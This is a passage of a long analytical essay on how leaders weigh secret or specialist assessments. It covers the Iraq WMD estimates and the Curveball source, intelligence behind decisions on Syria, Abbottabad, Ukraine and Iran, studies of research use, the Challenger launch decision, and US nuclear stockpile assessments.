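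Powell described the mobile plants to the Council on 5 February 2003. The National Security Archive notes that both American investigations traced his claim about biological weapons principally to Curveball. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had told Powell of the doubts about Curveball, which had grown milder as officials wrote them down and passed them to their superiors. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the other fabricator attended two of the preparatory meetings but did not realise the speech used that man's report. Powell might have learned more by asking who had questioned each source in person and which officials disagreed.

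After the invasion, investigators could check Curveball's account in ways that had been impossible from outside Iraq. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had begun there. Travel records showed he had been abroad at the time of the accident he described. When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

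Hindsight can make the earlier warnings look decisive, and the WMD Commission itself called it an occupational hazard. Many useful informants drink or are difficult to handle, and the inquiries did not work out how often informants like Curveball turn out to be right, so a reader cannot judge how much a hangover should count. The commission's main criticism does not depend on hindsight. It doubted that the agencies should have based such a broad conclusion almost entirely on one man they had never had access to, even if they had had no reason to distrust him. The earlier arithmetic on shared origins implies that a hundred reports from one liar are no better evidence than one.

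### How the caveats disappeared

Official statements about Iraq's biological weapons became more certain over two years, although Curveball remained the main source. In December 2000 an intelligence report said that a single source "suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, and that the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile plants for producing them. The October 2002 estimate said with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier joint estimates had said only that it could have them.

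Busy readers of an intelligence estimate rely on its key judgements, the summary at the front. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the major key judgements in the Iraq estimate either overstated the underlying reports or lacked support in them. The agencies wrote that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons, although their analysts believed this but did not know it. Where the agencies admitted a gap, they wrote that they were probably seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts, and so treated the gap as a reason to fear a larger arsenal.

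Three days after approving the estimate, the agencies published an unclassified paper with almost the same key judgements. The committee compared the two.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge" that all key aspects are active | States this as fact |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 tons, possibly 500 | "Probably" a few hundred tons |
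| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for a nuclear programme | "Some" specialists disagree |
| Drones | The Air Force disputes that they are mainly for delivering chemical or biological weapons | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological weapons |

The official in charge of the public paper said he had avoided "we" for reasons of style, because he did not know whether the paper would name an author. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that the contents were assessments. His reasons may explain why "we judge" was missing, but he could have written that little was known about the chemical stockpile without using "we". A public paper on Iraq from 1998 used "we" only once and still expressed doubt with terms such as "probably" and "apparently".

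The officials who drafted the estimate gave a security reason for hiding which agencies disagreed about the tubes. They worried that if Iraq learned an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it would know that this was a plausible cover story. The worry was reasonable, but because the public was told only that "some" specialists disagreed, it could not tell that the dissenters included the government's own nuclear experts.

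The British government published its own dossier in September 2002, in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which prepares assessments for ministers. RFE/RL (2004) quotes Butler's finding that the dossier's language may have left readers thinking there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) also quotes his view that the committee's name put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. Secrecy also weakened checking inside government, because officials withheld an important report from the defence intelligence experts best able to judge it, and the experts' managers decided its value without them.

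Members of Congress could have found more of the caveats in the full 92-page estimate. Four senators had asked for it that September. The agencies wrote it in under three weeks, largely by reusing language from older papers, and did not show it to outside experts. Few members seem to have read it before the Senate voted on the war on 11 October. In a Washington Post story excerpted by OODA Loop (2004), aides who guarded the document said that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary.

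Later, 22 senators said they had read the entire estimate, according to The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. Senators had an obvious reason to say so once the war had become unpopular. But the lower figure comes from unnamed aides, and the committee told The Hill there was no record of who had read the estimate. A former congressional intelligence aide was certain the number was below ten.

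Senator Patrick Leahy said the findings in the full intelligence estimate were enough to make him vote against the war, while Senator Pat Roberts said the estimate had convinced him that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In the full text, they would have seen the agencies' disagreements about the aluminum tubes and the drones, but not the problems with the source known as Curveball.

### Analytic error or political pressure

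The American inquiries mainly blamed the agencies. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and the WMD Commission thought it reasonable for analysts to start by suspecting that Iraq was hiding weapons again. But analysts then came to presume that it was, and contrary evidence did not change their minds. The aluminium tubes had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes Iraq had declared in 1996, but most agencies still thought they were for enriching uranium and treated Iraq's explanation as a cover story. The Butler Review also noticed a tendency to overreact to previous errors.

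Neither American inquiry found evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons, and the commission reported that analysts "universally" denied that pressure had altered their work. According to the Acronym Institute's summary, Butler found no deliberate distortion by politicians. Chilcot found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. Tony Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, but Chilcot found that it had not.

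*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that three Democratic senators on the committee disagreed and added their own view that there had been pressure.

Rovner's essay for FPRI makes the fullest case for politicisation, based mainly on timing. He argues that analysts were candid about how little they knew until the middle of 2002. American and British leaders then needed public support for confronting Iraq, and the estimates became more alarming and more certain. The upper figure of 500 tons of chemical agent, for example, came from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 war. A press officer in the British prime minister's office suggested advertising that the dossier's unsupported assertions came from intelligence. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and reported no sign of revived weapons programmes, but neither country's agencies seriously reconsidered their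 estimates. Rovner thinks this was partly because they would have had to admit a public mistake.

Paul Pillar was the senior American intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia when the Iraq assessments were written. In 2006 he argued in Foreign Affairs that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and that analysts could sense which conclusions were welcome. He knew the process firsthand, but he also had a stake in how people explained its failure, since he had overseen the public paper.

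The timing of the political pressure fits some judgements better than others. CIA analysts were already saying in October 2001 that Iraq was producing biological agents, well before the summer when Rovner thinks the pressure began, so pressure is not needed to explain why they believed Curveball. The claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons rested mainly on satellite images of trucks at ammunition depots, taken from March 2002 onwards. Analysts misread this new evidence, but even so it could not show that Iraq had 500 tons. The case for political influence is strongest for the public paper, which a White House committee had requested in May, months before any senator asked for an estimate.

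The analysts' denials are weak evidence against Rovner, because an analyst who admitted to bending a judgement would be confessing to misconduct, and one who was swayed by the mood of the government might not know it. The commission's own report suggests that politics mattered inside the CIA after the invasion. Some analysts said that managers were slow to disown Curveball because they worried about how doing so would look to the agency's leaders and the administration. The CIA's inspector general instead attributed the delay to the unfinished search in Iraq, the effort to get access to Curveball, and disagreements among the analysts.

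Repeated questioning is hard to interpret, as Jervis warned. A statement in the Congressional Record (2006) describes policymakers repeatedly asking analysts the same question about a supposed link between Iraq and al-Qaida, and treats this as pressure. But Powell also went over his material repeatedly, to remove weak claims. To distinguish pressure from scrutiny, an investigator would need to know whether leaders questioned welcome answers as hard as unwelcome ones.

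The inquiries looked for attempts to make analysts change their conclusions, so they could easily have missed what Rovner calls indirect politicisation. The inquiries' account and Rovner's could therefore both be largely right. The agencies would probably have been wrong about Iraq without any pressure, but the need to persuade the public probably made them sound surer than they were. Some leaders then made claims that went further than the agencies' own. Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the second phase of the committee's investigation found that several of the administration's claims had no support in the intelligence of the time.

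### The reforms and whether they worked

Reformers in both countries tried to make weak sources and disagreements more visible. Defense HUMINT began to reissue a fabricator's old reports with a warning attached, so that analysts no longer had to remember which ones to ignore. The WMD Commission noted in 2005 that the agencies still could not electronically trace which finished papers had relied on a given source. Congress's 2004 intelligence reform act called for alternative analysis, a deliberate search for other explanations of the same evidence. In 2007, two directives for the American agencies set standards for describing sources and expressing uncertainty.

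The UK Government gave a senior officer the full-time job of overseeing how the Secret Intelligence Service evaluated its sources. The service agreed a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more experts when necessary. Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) assessments gained a box describing the evidence behind them and, where the committee could not agree, a note of the dissent. A new team would challenge drafts. The government promised to keep its own case separate from the JIC's assessment in any future publication.

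There is much less evidence that any of this worked. The government's 2005 report lists what officials had done or planned but does not report whether assessments had improved. A witness in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of Chilcot's report, said that every assessment since the Butler review had carried the new box on its front page. This shows that officials adopted the box, but not that ministers read it or gave less weight to poorly supported claims. The experiments on stated confidence suggest that readers may misunderstand the box.

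The more mechanical reforms would probably have helped in 2002. A recall system would have kept the known fabricator's report out of the estimate and Powell's speech, and with an honest description of the evidence, readers would have known that the claim about mobile plants depended almost entirely on one man. Organised dissent is less certain to help. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agencies had formal ways to challenge their assumptions before the war but did not use them. The CIA did hold a frank, face-to-face argument about Curveball on 19 December 2002, but the official who was right lost.

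## Later decisions on Syria, Bin Laden, Ukraine and Iran

The mistake over Iraq affected how officials treated secret intelligence for years. Enough is now public about four later decisions to compare them on the same five points.

| | Syria, 2007 | Abbottabad, 2011 | Ukraine, 2021–22 | Iran, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the evidence | Israel, then US agencies | The CIA | The US and Britain | Israel and US agencies |
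| What they shared | Photographs of the site | Competing odds, over many meetings | Conclusions and some evidence, but no raw intercepts | Israeli reports of weapons research |
| How sure they were | High confidence in a reactor, low in a weapons programme | From 30 to 95 per cent | Increasingly sure of an invasion, unsure of the date | Israel was alarmed; US agencies saw no decision to build a bomb |
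| What leaders did | Bush chose diplomacy; Israel bombed | Obama ordered a raid | Paris and Berlin relied on talks and threats of sanctions | Trump bombed three sites |
| What proved true | The reactor; its purpose is still an inference | Bin Laden was there | Russia invaded, but fought worse than expected | Iran's intentions remain unknown |

### Syria

By 2006 American satellites had photographed a large, plain building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, but analysts could not tell what it was for. In spring 2007 U.S. intelligence agencies acquired dozens of ground-level photographs of it, inside and out, and concluded that it was a nuclear reactor. A year later, the officials who briefed reporters in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) would not say where the photographs had come from. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoir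 that a foreign intelligence partner had supplied them, and later accounts identify the partner as Israel.

The analysts could check the photographs against their own satellite images. They traced a ventilation duct inside the building to a window, then found the same duct and window in the satellite images. The tubes in the top of the reactor also matched those at Yongbyon in North Korea, and no other country had built a reactor of this type in 35 years.

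The agencies told Bush with high confidence that the building was a reactor and that North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear work for a decade. They had medium confidence that North Korea was helping at this site, and low confidence that the reactor was for a weapons programme. They still believed it was for weapons because they could see no other use for the plutonium, but they had found no work on a bomb and no plant in the area for extracting plutonium from used fuel. One official insisted to reporters that the confidence levels described how much evidence the agencies had and did not mean "more or less sure".

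Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the reactor. By Bush's own account, he replied that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies would call it a weapons programme. His officials had considered combining diplomacy with the threat of force to make Syria dismantle the reactor. Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence and bombed the building on 6 September 2007. The American officials said that Israel had neither sought nor received American approval.

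Bush may have made the common mistake of taking "low confidence" to mean "unlikely". But he would also have had to defend the attack in public, four years after invading Iraq, and for that he needed evidence as well as a belief. An attack could also have harmed the two countries to different degrees. Suppose both governments thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the reactor was for weapons. Israel should attack if bombing the reactor would do it 30 per cent as much harm as a Syrian nuclear weapon would, but the United States should not if its figure was 80 per cent. The two governments could therefore agree about the evidence and both be right to act as they did.

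Syria demolished the ruins that October, which exposed concrete structures where analysts had expected them from the photographs. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. The intelligence agencies' weakest claim, about the building's purpose, is still the hardest to check.

The caveat about that claim was easy to miss. When the administration disclosed the affair in April 2008, the White House said in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that there was "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. Reporters at the background briefing heard about the low confidence only when they asked about a weapons programme. Most of Congress had waited seven months to hear anything, and The Washington Times (2008) reports that leading members complained of a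 "veil of secrecy".

### Abbottabad

In spring 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The evidence was circumstantial, and much of it would also have fitted another terrorist leader, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) collects the published accounts of a meeting that March at which President Obama asked how likely it was that bin Laden was there. The leader of the CIA team said 95 per cent, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60. Most estimates were near 80 per cent, and a few were as low as 30 or 40. Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, was one of the doubters and put the chance at about 40 per cent, according to a Bob Woodward article quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011).

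Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion". He reportedly put the odds that Bin Laden was in the compound at fifty-fifty, and he launched the raid in May.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the range of estimates need not have confused anyone. If one urn holds 40 red marbles out of 100 and another holds 80, and you cannot tell which is which, your chance of drawing a red marble is 60 per cent. In the same way, a president who hears estimates of 40 and 80 per cent and finds them equally plausible should act as if he had heard 60 per cent. If he acts on a lower figure, he gives the lower estimate more weight even though he considers both equally plausible. People often do this because they dislike betting on unknown odds.

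On this view, a range of probabilities does not help in choosing between a raid and doing nothing. Obama also could not tell from the advisers' range how far new intelligence might move the estimate, which he needed to know to decide whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given him one probability and a statement of how much it might change.

Whether to average advisers' estimates depends on why they differ. If two advisers start at even odds and each reaches 80 per cent on separate evidence, the combined estimate is 94 per cent. If both have read the same file, it stays at 80. In Mark Bowden's book on the raid, Morell tells Obama that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and that their estimates differed because of past experience. Analysts who had recently had success hunting al-Qaeda were confident, while those who, like Morell, had been through the Iraq estimates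 were wary. An average is about right in that case, though the plain average of 95, 80, 60 and 40 is about 69, well above fifty-fifty. Obama would have been wrong to lower the figure merely because his advisers disagreed, but not if he thought the wary ones had better judgement.

*The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that Obama meant to put the odds at 50 per cent, and argues that he made the decision without knowing whether Bin Laden was there. A week after the raid, in a remark replayed by WUSF (2014), Obama called it "a 55-45 situation" and added that nobody could say definitively that Bin Laden was there. That could be an estimate or an admission that he didn't know. The dispute matters less than it seems, because if Obama thought the raid worthwhile at any chance above 25 per cent, for example, even his advisers' lowest estimate was high enough to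 go ahead.

The raid found Bin Laden, but this does little to show which adviser had judged the evidence best. Finding him was only about 2.4 times as likely under the team leader's estimate of 95 per cent as under Leiter's estimate of 40 per cent. Obama's decision would have been just as reasonable, given what he knew that spring, if a drug dealer had been living in the compound instead.

### Ukraine

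From the autumn of 2021 the United States and Britain warned their allies that Russia might be preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Brussels Times' *US warned of Russian invasion for months but EU dithered*, which summarises a Washington Post reconstruction, says that only Britain and the Baltic states took the American warning seriously at NATO headquarters. Other allies, notably France and Germany, doubted that Russia would invade, or would attack on the scale Washington predicted.

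French officials remembered Iraq. For *Diplomacy at All Costs* (2025), Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues interviewed French diplomats, defence officials and officers about those months. One high-ranking officer said officials had suspected the Americans of lying about how precise their intelligence was, and of trying to push France into "something very aggressive".

But the French accepted Washington's account of the troop movements, which their own military intelligence had also recorded. They disagreed about what Vladimir Putin intended. They thought he was massing forces to extract concessions from Ukraine, because the losses from an invasion would be too great for him and he could get most of what he wanted by subversion and economic pressure. On that theory, the build-up was weak evidence of an invasion, because a convincing bluff would also need a lot of troops.

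The French had thought the Russian army unready for a major war. In January 2022, American and British reports showed that Russia now had the capabilities for a large offensive. The French then expected it to control Ukraine within days if it invaded, but they still thought Putin would find the consequences too severe.

The Americans insisted that an attack was imminent but could not tell the French how they knew. Allies could count the tanks themselves, but they had to trust the American and British assessment of Putin's intentions. An account excerpted on the link-sharing site Seenthis says that Washington and London withheld the raw intercepts and the nature of their human sources, which were essential to working out Putin's plans, and that this especially frustrated the French and Germans.

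It is hard to say whether more openness would have helped much, because an intercept would have had to outweigh other reasons to doubt that Russia would launch a large-scale invasion. French defence officials ran war games with outside experts on Russia and Ukraine, all of whom thought such an invasion very unlikely. Some French officials also believed what Russian diplomats told them, and Ukraine's own government was saying that it did not expect such a war.

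Germany had similar doubts and a larger economic stake in being right. In the companion study, *A Friendship Betrayed* (2025), a senior German official recalls the general view that Putin looked ready to attack but would have "to be crazy to do it". The official also describes a strong industrial lobby, especially over gas. Germany did make some preparations, mostly economic, and on 22 February it halted the certification of Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia. When Russia invaded two days later, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv, and special forces had to rescue him.

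His service later said that it had warned the government. Michaels reports in *Caught off guard?* that critics blame the service for failing to issue strong warnings, while its officials say that nobody heeded its warnings. If the critics are right, the chancellor could weigh his own agency's doubts against the American report, which makes his disbelief easier to understand.

The officials in these retrospectives spoke anonymously after the invasion, when they had good reason to blame Iraq or American secrecy rather than their own judgement. Much of the German study also rests on one person. The French interviews are more convincing because several of the speakers admit to misreading Putin, and one to "a certain naivety". Britain's response also makes it harder to put most of the blame on Iraq. British agencies had been as wrong as the American ones in 2003, yet Britain believed the warning.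 It could examine much of the evidence because it had helped to collect it.

Even if French officials had fully believed the American assessments, French policy might not have changed much. They expected Ukraine to lose quickly, so they thought weapons would achieve little and might give Putin a pretext. The American agencies had also overrated the Russian army, so accepting their assessments would not necessarily have changed that view. According to The Washington Times (2022), General Tod Wolters, the senior American commander in Europe, conceded "a degree of miscalculation" on this point.

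Washington and London also took the unusual step of publishing much of their warning. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* describes how they exposed Russian plans and pretexts in advance, and argues that this works better against disinformation than reporting on it afterwards. Publication made the warning easier to trust because anyone could compare the claims about troops with commercial satellite images. The agencies were also publicly risking their reputations, and another false alarm after Iraq would have been especially damaging, which gave others more reason to take the warning seriously. The United States was also trying to prevent an invasion this time, whereas in 2003 it had used intelligence to argue for its own.

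The claims about Putin's decision were no easier to check than before. Officials who described them to The Intercept (2022) refused to identify the intelligence behind them, which made its quality difficult to judge. Intelligence officers worried about losing their sources, and officials worried that false alarms would damage their credibility. Two dates American officials had mentioned, 20 January and 16 February, passed without an attack. Putin could have postponed the attack because Washington had announced it, so the missed dates did not necessarily mean the intelligence was wrong.

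Of the audiences for the warnings, Kyiv had the most to lose from public alarm. *Operation Overshare* (Harper's, 2022) notes that the disclosures did not please the Ukrainians. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Joe Biden in January to tone down the messages because they were causing panic in the markets. He doubted an invasion until very late, and his commanders expected any attack to come mainly in the east. It is hard to tell from his public statements what he believed. Even if he privately thought the warning had an even chance of being right, he might still have denied it in public to stop money and people leaving the country while he prepared.

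### Iran

Before attacking Iran in June 2025, Israel gave Washington intelligence that Iranian scientists had resumed research useful for a nuclear weapon, including work on an explosive trigger. *Israel Built Its Case for War with Iran on New Intelligence* (Ward, Seligman and Volz, 2025) reports that the American officials who saw the intelligence were not convinced that Iran had decided to build a bomb. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told senators in March that Iran was not building one. *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (Lillis and Cohen, 2025) cites four people familiar with an American assessment that Iran was up to three years from being able to produce and deliver a bomb.

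Few disputed Iran's ability to enrich uranium. In May the Defense Intelligence Agency had judged that Iran could probably make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon in less than a week, according to Just Security's *Why War?*. People disagreed about Iran's intent and how long it would take to turn the uranium into a weapon. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* says that the two allies were relying on shared intelligence before the strikes and traces their different conclusions to doctrine, risk tolerance and assumptions. As with France in 2022, sharing the data did not settle what the adversary intended to do.

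President Donald Trump publicly dismissed his own agencies' view. When reporters reminded him of Gabbard's testimony, he replied that he did not care what she had said and that he thought Iran was very close to having a weapon. On 21 June he announced that American forces had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

In *Intelligence, Strategy, and the Israeli-Iranian War*, published the day before, Rovner (2025) saw this as neglect, consistent with Trump's habits in his first term. He compared it with 1967, when Israel gave President Johnson a gloomy analysis of its chances in a coming war with its neighbours, hoping to get more support. Johnson asked the CIA, which predicted a quick Israeli victory, and used its estimate to turn the request down. Israel won the war in six days. In Rovner's view, an independent estimate gives a president bargaining power with an ally, and Trump was wasting it.

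Trump may instead have acted on what Iran could do, without believing Israel's evidence about what it intended. Iran could be close to a bomb and still not have decided to build one, and one senior American official told CNN that it was "about as close as you can get" without building a weapon. A president who feared that Iran could make that decision in secret might bomb its facilities anyway. The attack had also become less risky because Israel already controlled the air. But Trump's public statements fit Rovner's reading better, since he went further than the agencies on timing. Sherman (2025) reports that he said Iran was "weeks away" from a bomb, while experts thought a usable one would take anywhere from months to two years.

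The public has not seen Israel's evidence and does not know what Trump heard in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Israeli intelligence changed his mind or supported a decision he had already made. Nobody can now find out what Iran would have done if left alone. The damage is also in dispute. Within days of the strikes, Fortune (2025) reported on a leaked early American assessment that they had set Iran back by only a few months. Trump rejected the assessment and insisted that the sites were "totally destroyed". In March 2026 Gabbard told senators in writing that the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme, according to Asianet Newsable's *Iran Was NOT Rebuilding Nukes!*. The agencies may have learned more in the meantime, or they may have moved towards the president's language.

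But Gabbard also wrote that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability, whereas Trump had justified joining a new war against Iran that February by calling the country an imminent threat. She left this finding out of her spoken remarks, saying she had run short of time. NDTV's *Tulsi Gabbard 'Predicted' Iran War Course Even Before Trump Greenlit It* relays a Wall Street Journal report that she had also warned Trump, days before he decided, that Iran would rush to close the Strait of Hormuz. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, concludes that the failure at each stage lay in the president's decisions, not in the analysis. The record from 2026 supports this conclusion better than the record from June 2025, when the agencies had made no prediction that events could test.

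### What went with uptake

An evaluator's record mattered in these cases, but less than one might expect. The intelligence failure on Iraq made Morell cautious in 2011 and the French suspicious in 2022. The American agencies were right about Ukraine when several allies doubted them, but that did not get Trump to listen to them three years later. The experiments on advice suggest that people may remember a famous mistake for longer than a success, though Trump may have had other reasons.

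Analysts worried more than leaders did about the evaluator's interest in the outcome. Israel wanted American support in both 2007 and 2025. In 2007, American analysts compared Israel's photographs with their own images, and Bush acted on their grades. In 2025, analysts examined Israel's evidence and found that it did not prove Israel's claim, but the president took little notice.

The drawbacks of acting explain some choices that look like disbelief. Bush accepted that Syria had a reactor but declined to bomb it, and Zelensky would have damaged Ukraine's economy by agreeing with Biden in public.

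Whether an assessment fit what leaders already believed seems to be the best predictor of whether they accepted it. The Baltic governments had long feared Russia and believed the warning about Ukraine, while the French and Germans doubted it because they thought a major war would be irrational. Trump was already sure about Iran. But historians often infer a leader's earlier beliefs from what he said while deciding, which may make the match look closer than it was.

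Four cases cannot show how much any of these factors matters. If each of the four factors is either high or low, there are 16 possible combinations, and four cases cover at most four. The cases are also famous, were chosen with their outcomes known, and all involved American agencies. Leaders must have accepted or shelved many other secret reports without anyone writing about it.

The outcome is also a poor guide to the quality of the decision, because a good decision can be based on a wrong report. For example, an official might have sent anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in January 2022 because she had read that the Ukrainian army would collapse and guerrillas would need them. The army held and used the missiles to defend Kyiv.

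## Studies of organisations that depend on specialist evaluators

Presidents and prime ministers make too few comparable decisions for anyone to measure their habits well. Less senior officials read evaluations every week, and researchers have asked many of them what makes a report worth using. Good public records also exist for some organisations, such as NASA, whose leaders rely on specialists to judge whether a machine is safe.

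### Why officials use some evaluations and ignore others

In *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), the sociologist Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas reported interviews with 155 officials at American mental health agencies. The officials read summaries of real studies, rated each study's features, and said how likely they were to take it into account in their work. Weiss and Bucuvalas then examined which features were associated with a higher stated likelihood of use.

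Studies did better when they were relevant to the official's job. Officials also seemed to apply a truth test and a utility test. The truth test was whether they could rely on a study, which they judged by the quality of the research and its fit with what they already knew. The utility test was whether the study could help them, either by giving practical guidance or by challenging what their agency was doing. A study showing that a programme had failed could do well on both tests if it challenged the agency's policy but matched what the official had seen.

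The quality of the research mattered more when a study's findings were unexpected. An official who cannot see the methods behind a restricted evaluation has little way to judge its quality and must fall back on what she already believes. Secrecy therefore weakens a report mainly when its findings contradict her beliefs, because it hides the evidence most likely to change her mind. This could help explain why leaders' existing beliefs seemed to matter so much in the decisions on Ukraine and Iran.

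Evaluators may also misjudge what their readers want. Weiss and Weiss (1981), in *Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health research*, compared how 155 decision-makers and 100 social scientists judged research. The two groups' judgements were similar, which the social scientists had not expected. But both papers record what officials said about research, so they are better evidence of what officials value than of what officials do when money or a career is at stake. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use* observes that social scientists have been better at describing how policymakers use research than at predicting it.

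A study can influence policy without changing any particular decision. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, set out seven ways of thinking about the use of research. According to AcaWiki's summary, she thought most social research worked by "enlightenment", meaning that its ideas spread gradually among informed people and changed how they thought about a problem. A restricted evaluation has few readers, so it can seldom influence policy this way. It usually has to persuade particular people before they make a particular decision.

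Officials also gather information that they never use. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March argued that people ask for information partly to show that a decision was proper. Eight to Late (2012), a blog that discusses the paper, explains that people may judge a decision-maker's competence by how much information she has collected. Feldman and March proposed an explanation for the habit but did not measure how common it is. Secrecy probably makes the habit easier, because outsiders cannot check whether a report supports the decision it accompanies. If no result would have changed the decision, the official may have wanted the report mainly for show.

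### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In one of its booster rockets, hot gas had escaped through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work.

Before the Challenger accident, engineers had found damaged O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters after some flights. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches because of the damage, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's last flight did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

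On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and more hot gas had leaked past the first seal on that flight than on any other. In a telephone conference that evening, the company's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

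Marshall's managers did not like this advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify the danger.

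Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then agreed to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, signed the new recommendation and faxed it to NASA.

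At about half past eleven that night, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. They told him about rough seas in the area where ships were to recover the boosters, but not about the O-rings. Aldrich later testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections. NASA's head of space flight Jesse Moore, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known either. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known.

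At five in the morning, William Lucas, Marshall's director, learned that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F. But he also saw Kilminster's signed fax, which made the divided company look unanimous. He took the matter as settled and told neither Moore nor Aldrich.

Lund testified that NASA had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, but on the night before the Challenger launch he felt he had to prove that the boosters would fail, and he couldn't. By requiring that proof before they would delay, the managers set the action threshold as if a delay were about as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew.

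The Presidential Commission blamed managers at both organisations. It said that Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them, and that Thiokol's management changed its advice to please a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission thought the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to prevent a predictable accident.

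The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed that the managers had knowingly taken a gamble. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to see O-ring damage as normal because shuttles kept returning safely with it, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the managers followed NASA's rules as they understood them on the night before the launch. She also thought that the way NASA divided its work and reporting could keep senior officials ignorant without anyone setting out to deceive them.

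Some of the testimony supports Vaughan. Mulloy said that no launch rule had been broken, so the question belonged at his level, and that Thiokol had resolved it. He had an interest in saying so, but Aldrich, whom the silence had harmed, described something similar. Marshall did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the anomaly reporting system never brought it to Aldrich's office. Even the Presidential Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the joint as "an acceptable flight risk".

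Vaughan's account is less convincing about the half-hour in which Thiokol reversed its advice. The managers had no new test results, and their customer had just objected strongly. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had much effect on him, but the commission's explanation fits the timing better. The remedy also depends on which account is right. Better managers might have stopped the launch if the commission was right, but if Vaughan was right, honest successors under the same rules could easily make the same mistake.

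The number of managers between Thiokol and the top of NASA was a problem in itself. A doubt had to pass from the contractor to Marshall, then to Aldrich, then to Moore. If each handover had an 80 per cent chance of preserving the doubt, it would reach Moore only about half the time, even if nobody wanted to hide anything.

### Nuclear weapons that presidents cannot test

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so a president has to rely on specialists to judge whether the weapons still work. Congress gave their yearly assessment its present legal basis in December 2002, according to notes to the U.S. Code, and designed it so that their findings would reach the president unaltered.

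The U.S. Code requires the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the military commander in charge of nuclear forces to each assess the weapons they are responsible for and submit a report by 1 December. The directors traditionally write theirs as signed letters. All four officials must state whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve any problem, and identify anything that limited their ability to judge. The directors must also comment on whether their scientific tools are adequate.

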